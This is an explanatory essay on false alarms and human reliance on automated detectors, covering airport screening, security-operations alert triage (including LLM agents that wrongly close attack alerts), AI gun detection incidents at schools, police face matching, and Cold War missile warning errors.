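An airport could compare how often screeners detect familiar inserted threat images, new ones and real objects carried by undercover testers. If screeners did much worse with the real objects, their scores on the inserted images would be misleading. Peltier and Becker cite miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the rarity of threats, clever concealment or something else caused the misses.

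Artificial bombs could also change how screeners treat the explosives software, depending on whether the software marks them. If it marked them as often as real ones, a larger share of its marks would be correct, and screeners would have more reason to follow them. If it never marked them, screeners would repeatedly find bombs in unmarked bags. The software would then seem worse than it is, but screeners would also have a reason to keep searching unmarked bags.

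## Intrusion alerts in computer networks

The people who guard a large computer network can't look at everything that happens on it, so they see little besides the events that software has flagged. If the software misses an attack, they usually get no other chance to notice it. Airport screeners, by contrast, look at every bag, whether or not the software marks it.

Many of these people work in a *security operations centre*, a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Detection software compares records of logins, program launches and network traffic with a set of rules, and raises an alert when a record matches one. A first-line analyst gathers evidence about the alert, then closes it or *escalates* it to a more senior colleague. First-line analysts are often beginners. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university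 centre with 10 to 20 part-time student analysts and only two full-time ones.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that didn't succeed, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. For example, a nightly backup can correctly trigger a rule that detects unusual file copying, but nobody needs to act. Hospital monitors produce many alarms of the same kind.

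### How few false alarms a detector can afford

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 20 records in a million. If a detector caught all 20, about 66% of its alarms would be true at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true at the lower false-alarm rate.

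Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the last of these detectors would give about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. He thought a security officer could in theory investigate that many, but would soon learn to ignore them all. He guessed from research in power stations and factories that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false, but noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The Berlin students who could check alarms, however, mostly did so even when 90% were false, unless they were very busy.

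Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his requirement, though a few came close to it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation for a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher concedes that the problem is smaller for software that analyses whole sessions instead of packets. He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for at least five different quantities, including the share of attacks that a detector misses.

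### An experiment on analysts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports the kind of test that Axelsson had found missing. The 52 volunteers came from computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two computer security courses at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each played a junior analyst judging "impossible travel" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time elapsed. False alarms had innocent causes, such as a mobile device or a borderline travel time.

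For each alert, the volunteers saw details such as the number of failed logins and the type of internet provider. They could also consult a playbook with typical travel times and advice on what to look for. After five practice alerts, they decided whether to escalate each of 50 more. (Two more alerts checked their attention, and the researchers dropped one volunteer who failed.) One group received 25 true alerts and 25 false ones, and the other received seven true and 43 false. The paper reports false alarm rates of 50% and 86%, but these are the shares of alerts that were false, so the predictive values were 50% and 14%.

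| Result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for all alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, the share of true alerts they escalated. This was a weak test, because volunteers in the second group saw only seven true alerts each. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people detected a smaller share of malicious emails when 99% of all emails were harmless, so a low-prevalence effect might appear only when attacks are much rarer.

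Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were true, differed greatly between the groups, mostly because one group received a higher proportion of false alerts. If volunteers in both groups had escalated 78% of true alerts and 28% of false ones, precision would still have been 74% in the first group and 31% in the second. The volunteers also made about the same share of correct decisions in both groups, so the experiment gives little reason to think that false alarms made them worse at judging an alert.

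A higher false-alarm rate slowed the volunteers, who spent an average of 21 seconds on each alert when 86% were false, compared with 16 seconds when half were. They may have needed longer to recognise an attack because they had seen so few, or false alerts may take longer to judge, but the researchers didn't compare the times for true and false alerts. Volunteers had 50 alerts to read at either rate. A centre that removed false alerts would probably save more time than the experiment showed, because its analysts would also have fewer alerts to read.

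The paper's averages imply that the volunteers with fewer false alarms escalated about 28% of them, compared with 23% in the other group, though the paper doesn't report these percentages. We would expect a difference in this direction if they trusted the system more, but it could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, they escalated fewer false alerts in total, about seven each instead of ten. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were right, so they had less opportunity to develop trust than the Berlin students did.

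### Silencing alerts with exclusions

When a rule keeps raising false alarms, its maintainer usually adds an *exclusion*, which stops the rule from raising alerts in a particular circumstance. For example, if the nightly backup triggers a rule about copying files, the maintainer can exclude the backup program. This takes a few minutes and leaves the rest of the rule working.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to exclusions afterwards. Organisations rarely publish their detection rules, so the researchers used SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that practitioners contribute to and many organisations copy from. They analysed 8,234 changes to 2,355 rules over nine years. Their program counted a change as a new exclusion if it added something for the rule to ignore without adding anything for it to detect. To test the program, one person labelled 120 changes by hand. This person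 agreed with 83% of the program's exclusions that they could judge, and the researchers estimated from the labels that the program found about 91% of all exclusions.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them. Three-quarters of the removals came within the first year, and hardly any came after the second. The notes on changes to exclusions suggest that false alarms prompted many of them. About 31% of these notes used words such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3% of the notes on changes that left exclusions alone.

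Even when a rule was the only one covering a type of attack, its exclusions lasted about as long as those on other rules, and 63 of 71 were still in force. One maintainer left a comment asking each organisation to replace a broad exclusion with exclusions for the specific programs it used. The broad exclusion has remained unchanged in the public rule for three and a half years.

The study has important limits. SigmaHQ is not the set of rules that any particular organisation runs, and some organisations may review their own copies more carefully. The person labelling changes couldn't decide how to label 27 of the 120. Most importantly, the researchers couldn't tell whether the excluded activity was harmless. If it always is, the exclusion removes false alarms without hiding any attacks and should be permanent. The persistence of exclusions suggests that maintainers seldom go back to check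 whether they cause harm, but it is not by itself evidence that they do.

### How a quieter rule can miss more attacks

Suppose a rule covers a type of attack that happens 20 times a year. It catches 16 of these attacks and gives 984 false alarms, so 1.6% of its alerts are true. A maintainer then adds an exclusion that removes 900 of the false alarms and six of the true ones. The number of alerts falls from 1,000 to 94, and each is more than six times as likely to be true. The hit rate also falls, from 80% to 50%, but the analysts cannot see this directly. Because they see fewer and more accurate alerts, they could reasonably conclude that the rule has improved.

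Raising a threshold can hide misses in the same way, but it mainly removes alerts with weak evidence, whereas an exclusion removes every alert of a certain kind, however strong the evidence.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review a rule after it raises an alert, so once an exclusion stops the alerts, nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it. This fits the pattern of early removals, though the researchers offer it only as a possible explanation. They propose giving each exclusion an expiry date and warning the maintainer when no other rule covers the same type of attack. A centre could also measure the hit rate directly by running authorised test events and counting how many produce an alert, much as hospital researchers simulate critical alarms.

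### AI that closes alerts

Organisations can also keep the same rules and have software sort the alerts before an analyst sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes systems that close harmless alerts automatically by imitating analysts' past decisions, with reportedly low miss rates. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search an organisation's logs and decide whether an alert deserves attention. In recent tests, some of them closed the alerts for a large share of real attacks.

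In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and had AI systems investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Attacks had caused 225 of them. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70%.

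The best of the five made a few searches before deciding whether to escalate or close an alert. Judging from its published scores, about 99% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks, so it would have looked almost perfect to an analyst who saw only those. But it also closed 91 alerts that were real attacks, about one in 12 of all the alerts it closed.

The systems often closed alerts about real attacks after a search found nothing. One system closed 99% of these alerts when none of its searches returned any records, but 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the system searched in the wrong place. Asking a system to review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

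Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate AI agents propose, challenge and settle each decision. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the system on the same alerts that had shown them what to fix. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from just two kinds of scanning.

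About 95% of the alerts that this system escalated were true. In the Berlin experiment, students whose alarms were nearly that reliable mostly acted without checking. But attacks caused 18% of the alerts in this test, compared with 0.01% at the centre described earlier. If the system had the same error rates at that centre, fewer than 1% of the alerts it escalated would be true, and analysts would have little reason to become complacent about them.

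*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. In simulated runs, a language model closed about 90% of false alerts, but it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts about real attacks. It closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors had caught, so analysts would have received no alerts about them. The share of attacks detected fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

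### Whether analysts check the AI's decisions

Analysts may never see the alerts that AI has closed. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts emails reported by employees as possible *phishing* (fraudulent messages meant to trick the recipient) and closes those it judges harmless without an analyst's review. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested what analysts would do if they saw the closed emails. Bono works for Microsoft, so this is a company's study of its own product.

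Each of 167 professional analysts sorted 25 emails. One group worked without AI, a second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two errors for each analyst, labelling one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts learned beforehand that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

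| Planted error | Analysts who got it wrong with AI | Analysts who got it wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The false reassurance clearly misled analysts, as it misled radiologists reading mammograms. The false alarms had no significant effect, and analysts who saw the verdicts spent longer on malicious emails, so they probably weren't just approving whatever the agent flagged. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and with groups of this size, the false alarms could have done anything from modestly reducing the rate of mistakes to raising it by about 25 percentage points.

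Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has judged harmless is of little use, because they tend to agree with it. Yet analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails planted among them. If the agent misses one malicious email in five, analysts would find about 70% of the malicious emails by reading only those it flags, and about 81% by reading the rest as well. In the experiment, that would mean reading 25 emails instead of five.

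As a less laborious safeguard, analysts could judge a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. A sample of 100 would soon expose the problem if one closed alert in 12 were an attack, as in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, but it would almost certainly contain no attacks if the rate were one in 10,000.

Other centres leave the final decision to a person. At the university centre, Banstola and colleagues built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report but doesn't close the alert. Analysts reused its output in over 90% of the cases where they consulted it. They were more willing to do so when the assistant presented its evidence so that they could easily verify it, including screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Reuse doesn't prove that they verified it, because the record is the same whether an analyst checks a correct report or copies it unread.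 *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there are few studies of how different signals of an AI's reliability affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

Without such studies, researchers who model humans and AI together have to make assumptions about how accurate the humans are. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, assume that analysts confirm 90% of the true alerts they review and 5% of the false ones. When analysts review only 12% of alerts, the model detects 97.1% of attacks, and 12.6% of harmless cases lead to action. When they review every alert, those figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that having people review every alert can reduce security.

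That conclusion depends on what happens to the alerts nobody reviews. The model assumes the system acts on all of them, so a reviewer can only make detection worse, by dismissing real attacks that the software has caught. In Microsoft's product, the agent has already closed the emails that nobody reviews, so reviewing them could only uncover more attacks.

The model also treats analysts' accuracy as constant, however many alerts they receive and however many are true, a limitation Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't show a cry-wolf effect or growing trust in a better system. If analysts instead confirmed 28% of false alerts, roughly the share in the Wilmington group whose alerts were half true, 4% of harmless cases would still lead to action under full review. Full review would then cut mistaken actions to about a third of their level under minimal review, rather than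 to about an eighteenth.

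## AI gun detection and police face matching

A security analyst who believes a false alert usually just wastes time, but police who respond to a false report of a gun in a school or a false face match may point their weapons at an innocent person or arrest one. Police and schools depend on people to catch these errors before anyone acts.

### The Kenwood High School alert

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security-camera footage for objects resembling guns. Its staff review the flagged images and forward those that seem to show a gun. Baltimore County in Maryland has used the software in all its public schools since spring 2024. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety office validate or cancel each forwarded alert and notify the police only if they validate it.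 Principals also receive the alerts, but only for their awareness.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice when gun-detection software flagged something in his hand. The software gave a 90% probability of a firearm, according to a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026 (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and movement of Allen's hand and the object's reflective surface had contributed to the error.

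Omnilert's reviewers agreed with the software. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen, who also saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

The table combines the official timeline with the dispatch time given in the lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to five school employees and ten police employees |
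| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over |
| 7:21 pm | Police send officers (according to the lawsuit) |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed all four and searched them. One officer then said, "It's the Omnilert." The officers had not seen the cancellation.

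The district's reviewers had corrected the error within two minutes, but the correction went out as a separate message, which the principal missed. She had opened the original alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture on her phone. The inspector general found that enlarging the picture could make a user overlook the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer instead accuses her of overriding it, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

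The message may also have become more certain as people passed it on. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt was missing from the report of a person with a weapon. Each person who heard the warning from a colleague also had less reason to suspect a software error. The lawsuit claims that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

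The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that the district loses control of the notifications once police are involved. A cancellation is therefore safer if it also goes directly to the police dispatcher.

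Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, so principals can't act on them. Its security director told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of flagged students who were playing with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count those alerts as false, and his team can resolve them without the police.

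### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, who was carrying a clarinet like a shouldered rifle. According to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), he was also wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. The company's reviewers forwarded the alert, the school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes.

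An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked at the images again and told him the suspected rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student hiding with others in the band room, questioned him and took no further action. Unlike at Kenwood, the officer received the correction before he met the student.

In both cases, the first human reviewers were wrong and people who looked again were right. First reviewers judge quickly and start with an image the software selected because it looks like a gun. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify a weapon in as little as three seconds. The Baltimore reviewers took up to two minutes and had a short video for context.

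First reviewers also have a reason to lean towards confirming the alert. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union says a reviewer who has only seconds will tend to call the object a weapon. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that the company had made an error and said school and police officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Reviewers who follow that policy will confirm many false alarms, even if they don't particularly trust the software.

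### How often a gun alert is true

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to Baltimore County between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required the district to notify police. The lawsuit therefore calls more than 99% of the alerts false. That figure may overstate the software's errors, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

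The number of real guns is missing from these figures, so a calculation of predictive value has to rely on assumptions. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day in the county. The table below uses these assumed figures:

- Omnilert forwards 12 false alerts every day of the year, or 4,380 a year (assumed from the lawyer's claim).
- A real gun is visible to the cameras ten times a year (assumed).
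- The software flags eight of the ten, and Omnilert's staff forward all eight (assumed).
- The district's reviewers validate 95% of alerts showing real guns and 0.5% of the others (assumed).

| Alerts | Number per year | Real guns among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | about 110,000 | 8 | 0.007% |
| Forwarded by Omnilert | 4,388 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Validated by the district | about 30 | 7.6 | 26% |
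| Cancelled by the district | about 4,358 | 0.4 | 0.01% |

Under the earlier rule for acting, sending police to a validated alert is worthwhile if a needless response does less than about a third of the harm of ignoring a real gun. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. If real guns were ten times rarer, only about 3% of validated alerts would involve one, and the case for an armed response would be weaker. A cancelled alert has about a one-in-11,000 chance of showing a real gun, so it can hardly justify police pointing guns at teenagers.

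The same assumed performance could sound excellent in an advertisement. With 7,000 cameras, 12 false alerts a day is one per camera every 19 months. Assuming each camera supplies 15 frames a second all day, the system would send a false alert for about one frame in 750 million. But a principal who receives an alert can't tell from either figure how likely the alert is to be real.

Vendors publish little about how accurate their gun detection systems are. Omnilert gives precise speeds for detection and verification, and ZeroEyes claims to have detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That count is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms and missed weapons. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes has released little public data on accuracy or false-positive rates. The Florida district gave no figures for confirmed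 threats.

Hit rates are hard to establish too. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's system was running. The system gave no warning. Omnilert told Undark that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). By that account, the software had no visible gun to recognise, so a hit rate measured only on visible guns would leave this case out. Undark also reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in places such as schools.

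A survivor of the shooting is suing Omnilert. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that the lawsuit quotes the company's claim of "unparalleled reliability". That claim does not include an error rate that anyone can check.

### Why the police still came

Trust based on few past false alarms does not explain the response at Kenwood well, because nearly all the forwarded alerts needed no police. The safety office, which reviewed the alerts, correctly cancelled this one. If the lawyer's 12 alerts a day were spread evenly across the county's 165 schools, each school would get one about every two weeks. A principal would have had some chance to learn that the alerts were usually false, but much less than the safety office had.

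Lack of training may also have contributed. The district said principals had received training in person, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records. UA.News reports that this principal had received no training.

Procedure and fear of a real gun explain the officers' behaviour better than confidence in the software does. One officer reportedly told the students that "AI is not the best" (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). An officer can believe that most gun alerts are false and still approach with his weapon drawn, because dismissing a real gun could get him or a student killed. Airline crews likewise follow the procedure for cargo-fire warnings, even though those warnings are almost always false.

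A few weeks later, despite the Kenwood incident, police responded to an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building, but nobody found a weapon.

A Pennsylvania high school stopped using a different AI weapons detector after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). This is closer to a cry-wolf effect, though it involved administrators abandoning a system, not officers ignoring an alarm. It is harder for an officer to ignore a report that a student has a gun than for a school to decide that a detector isn't worth having.

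Fewer false alarms would still have helped at Kenwood. Under the assumptions above, the safety office cancels more than 4,000 alerts a year, and someone could overlook any one of those cancellations. If people miss a constant share of them, halving the false alarms would halve the number missed. An alert that visibly changes to "cancelled" wherever it is open could prevent many of these misses without improving the detection software.

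### Why a face search finds someone

One of the two main ways police use face matching is the live scan, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. The Cardiff system discussed earlier worked this way. Most of its flags were wrong, but South Wales Police said that no false match had led to an arrest. Officers who stop a flagged person can check the person's identity on the spot, so even a system with many false alarms need not cause wrongful arrests.

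A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect can search a database of photographs for a name. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every stored photograph, and ranks the photographs by similarity. If it returns the top candidates without requiring a minimum similarity, a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns innocent people. Counting each search as one case, the false-alarm rate for these searches is 100%.

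A similarity threshold reduces false matches but may not eliminate them. At an assumed rate of one false match per million comparisons of different faces, a search of 49 million photographs would still produce about 49 false matches. The same software could be very reliable at unlocking a phone, which requires only one comparison.

Even when software has a high hit rate, its top candidate can often be the wrong person. If we assume that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and that the software ranks him first in 99% of those searches, the top candidate is the culprit in only about half of all searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy at finding people in the database, but a detective who took this as the chance that a match was right would think the match about twice as likely to be right as it is.

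Even a wrong candidate will resemble the culprit, because the software selects candidates by resemblance. Comparing their photographs is therefore a weak check, and so is asking a witness to pick the culprit from a group of photographs that includes the candidate's. A phone record or an alibi is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the candidate looks.

### Robert Williams's arrest

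In 2020, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described the arrest of Robert Williams, the first widely known wrongful arrest based on a police face match. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched 49 million photographs using a still from the shop's security video, and the results included an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The report sent to Detroit police stated that the result was not a positive identification and was not enough to justify an arrest.

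Detroit police showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. She picked Williams, although she had seen only the video of the theft. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the image from the shop next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

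The line-up appeared to corroborate the match but gave police almost no new information, because the contractor was comparing Williams's photograph with the same footage the software had used. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

Procedure is a more obvious explanation for this arrest than haste or trust in the software, because the line-up let police treat a lead as an identification. The arrest came 15 months after a shop theft, so haste can't explain it. There is also little sign that police believed the software rarely made mistakes. The report carried an explicit warning, and in 2020 Detroit's police chief said that the software used by itself would misidentify people about 96% of the time, though his remark isn't evidence of what the detective on the case believed.

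In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation reported that 15 of 23 police departments with detailed records of their face recognition use had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence linking them to the crime. This figure counts departments rather than arrests, so it can't show how often police skip corroboration. Wrongful arrests are also a biased sample of false matches, because the matches that detectives check and drop attract no attention.

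### When people reject an AI's accusation

An experiment on lie detection found that people can be too reluctant to believe an accusation from AI. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed responses from 373 people recruited online. Each read ten written accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline, and rated how truthful each account seemed. Each account came with a rating from a fictitious AI, from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true). One group saw an AI that was 89% accurate and the other saw one that was 54% accurate.

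People's ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when it rated an account deceptive, but only 5.3 points closer to "deceptive" when it rated an account truthful. The gap was larger when the AI rated an account deceptive with high confidence. People followed the accurate AI more closely than the inaccurate one, but their ratings still differed from its ratings by an average of 17 points when it rated an account deceptive.

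The accurate AI's own ratings were better than the final ratings of people who used it. Loconte and colleagues measured how often ratings would rank a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The AI's ratings did so about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for people's final ratings. People using the inaccurate AI scored 57%, not significantly better than that AI's own 54%.

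The scale itself may account for part of the effect of confidence. Someone who accepts an AI's accusation but gives a milder rating, such as −25 instead of −45, still departs from the AI's rating by 20 points. But this can't easily explain the whole result. When Loconte and colleagues measured the size of the departures regardless of direction, it grew with confidence for accusations but not for judgements of truthfulness. Softening every rating by the same proportion also wouldn't have made people worse at telling lies from true accounts.

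The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that people obey confident machines. It also fits the earlier finding that students relied too little on a decision aid that was right 90% of the time. But participants judged about as many lies as true accounts, received no bonus for being right, and had no reason to fear the consequences of letting a liar go. An officer approaching a possible gunman has much more to lose by doubting the alert. Participants could also read the whole account, and people tend to overestimate their ability to spot lies.

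A detective with a face match is in a more similar position, since he is deciding whether to accuse someone and usually has time to investigate. However, he asked for the search. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who chose to see a lie-detection algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown it automatically. Researchers could test whether this happens in police work by giving detectives realistic case files with correct and incorrect matches and recording what evidence they seek before requesting an arrest warrant.

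## Warnings of missile attack

An officer who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes to look for other evidence. A nuclear missile takes between eight and 35 minutes to reach its target, according to *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019). Every warning of a nuclear missile attack has so far been false. A country that launched its own missiles in response to a false warning could start a nuclear war by mistake.

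### Thousands of warnings a year

From 1977 to 1984, US early-warning systems gave an average of 2,598 warnings a year of possible missile attacks, or about 20,800 over the eight years. About 5% of them, roughly 1,000, required further evaluation. These figures come from a book by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems. Lauren Borja and M. V. Ramana cite them in an article that CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, republished.

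Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system after several false alarms in 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains why it produced so many warnings. The satellites detect missiles by the heat of their burning engines, and other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Less sensitive satellites would produce fewer false warnings but might miss a launch. Staff at the main command posts therefore discussed possible threats in a conference call, and brought in more senior people only if the threat persisted. They also held routine calls, for example when they repositioned a sensor. The table covers January 1979 to June 1980.

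| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, which brings in the president | 0 |

Duty officers took part in about seven conferences a day, so they had plenty of practice at recognising harmless events. The president, who had the most authority to act on an alarm, had no such practice.

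Two of the four threat assessment conferences were about real objects. In October 1979, a radar picked up part of a rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the first projections for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, were about missiles that appeared on computer screens but had never been launched.

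### The test scenario of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a report to President Carter, attached to the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

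NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the warning was false, so they began the alert procedure. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed discrepancies within a minute. In less than six minutes, staff concluded that the warning was false. By then, fighter aircraft and the airborne command post meant for the president had taken off in response.

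Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. UPI (2019) called it "nearly catastrophic", and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert level. He wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, though he had an interest in defending the system.

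### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200, according to *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter. A few minutes later, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed no missiles for the first 12 minutes, then 200, and later 220 that had supposedly all landed. NORAD's own screen showed nothing unusual.

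A failing chip caused the false warnings. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD couldn't see the altered messages because its own screen received the data by another route.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

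Even so, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Brown explained that Strategic Air Command took such precautions even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground might not survive an attack. This fits the earlier rule for acting. A very small chance of attack can justify starting an engine, because a needless start does little harm, but launching a missile requires near-certainty. The precautions still carry some risk, since an adversary who sees bombers preparing to take off may start preparing too.

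The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff resolved this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

Brown also worried about a cry-wolf effect, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. The crews' second response suggests they hadn't begun to ignore alarms after three days. However, the rules were soon changed to make them less responsive. Before June, the duty officer had to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, he usually had to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

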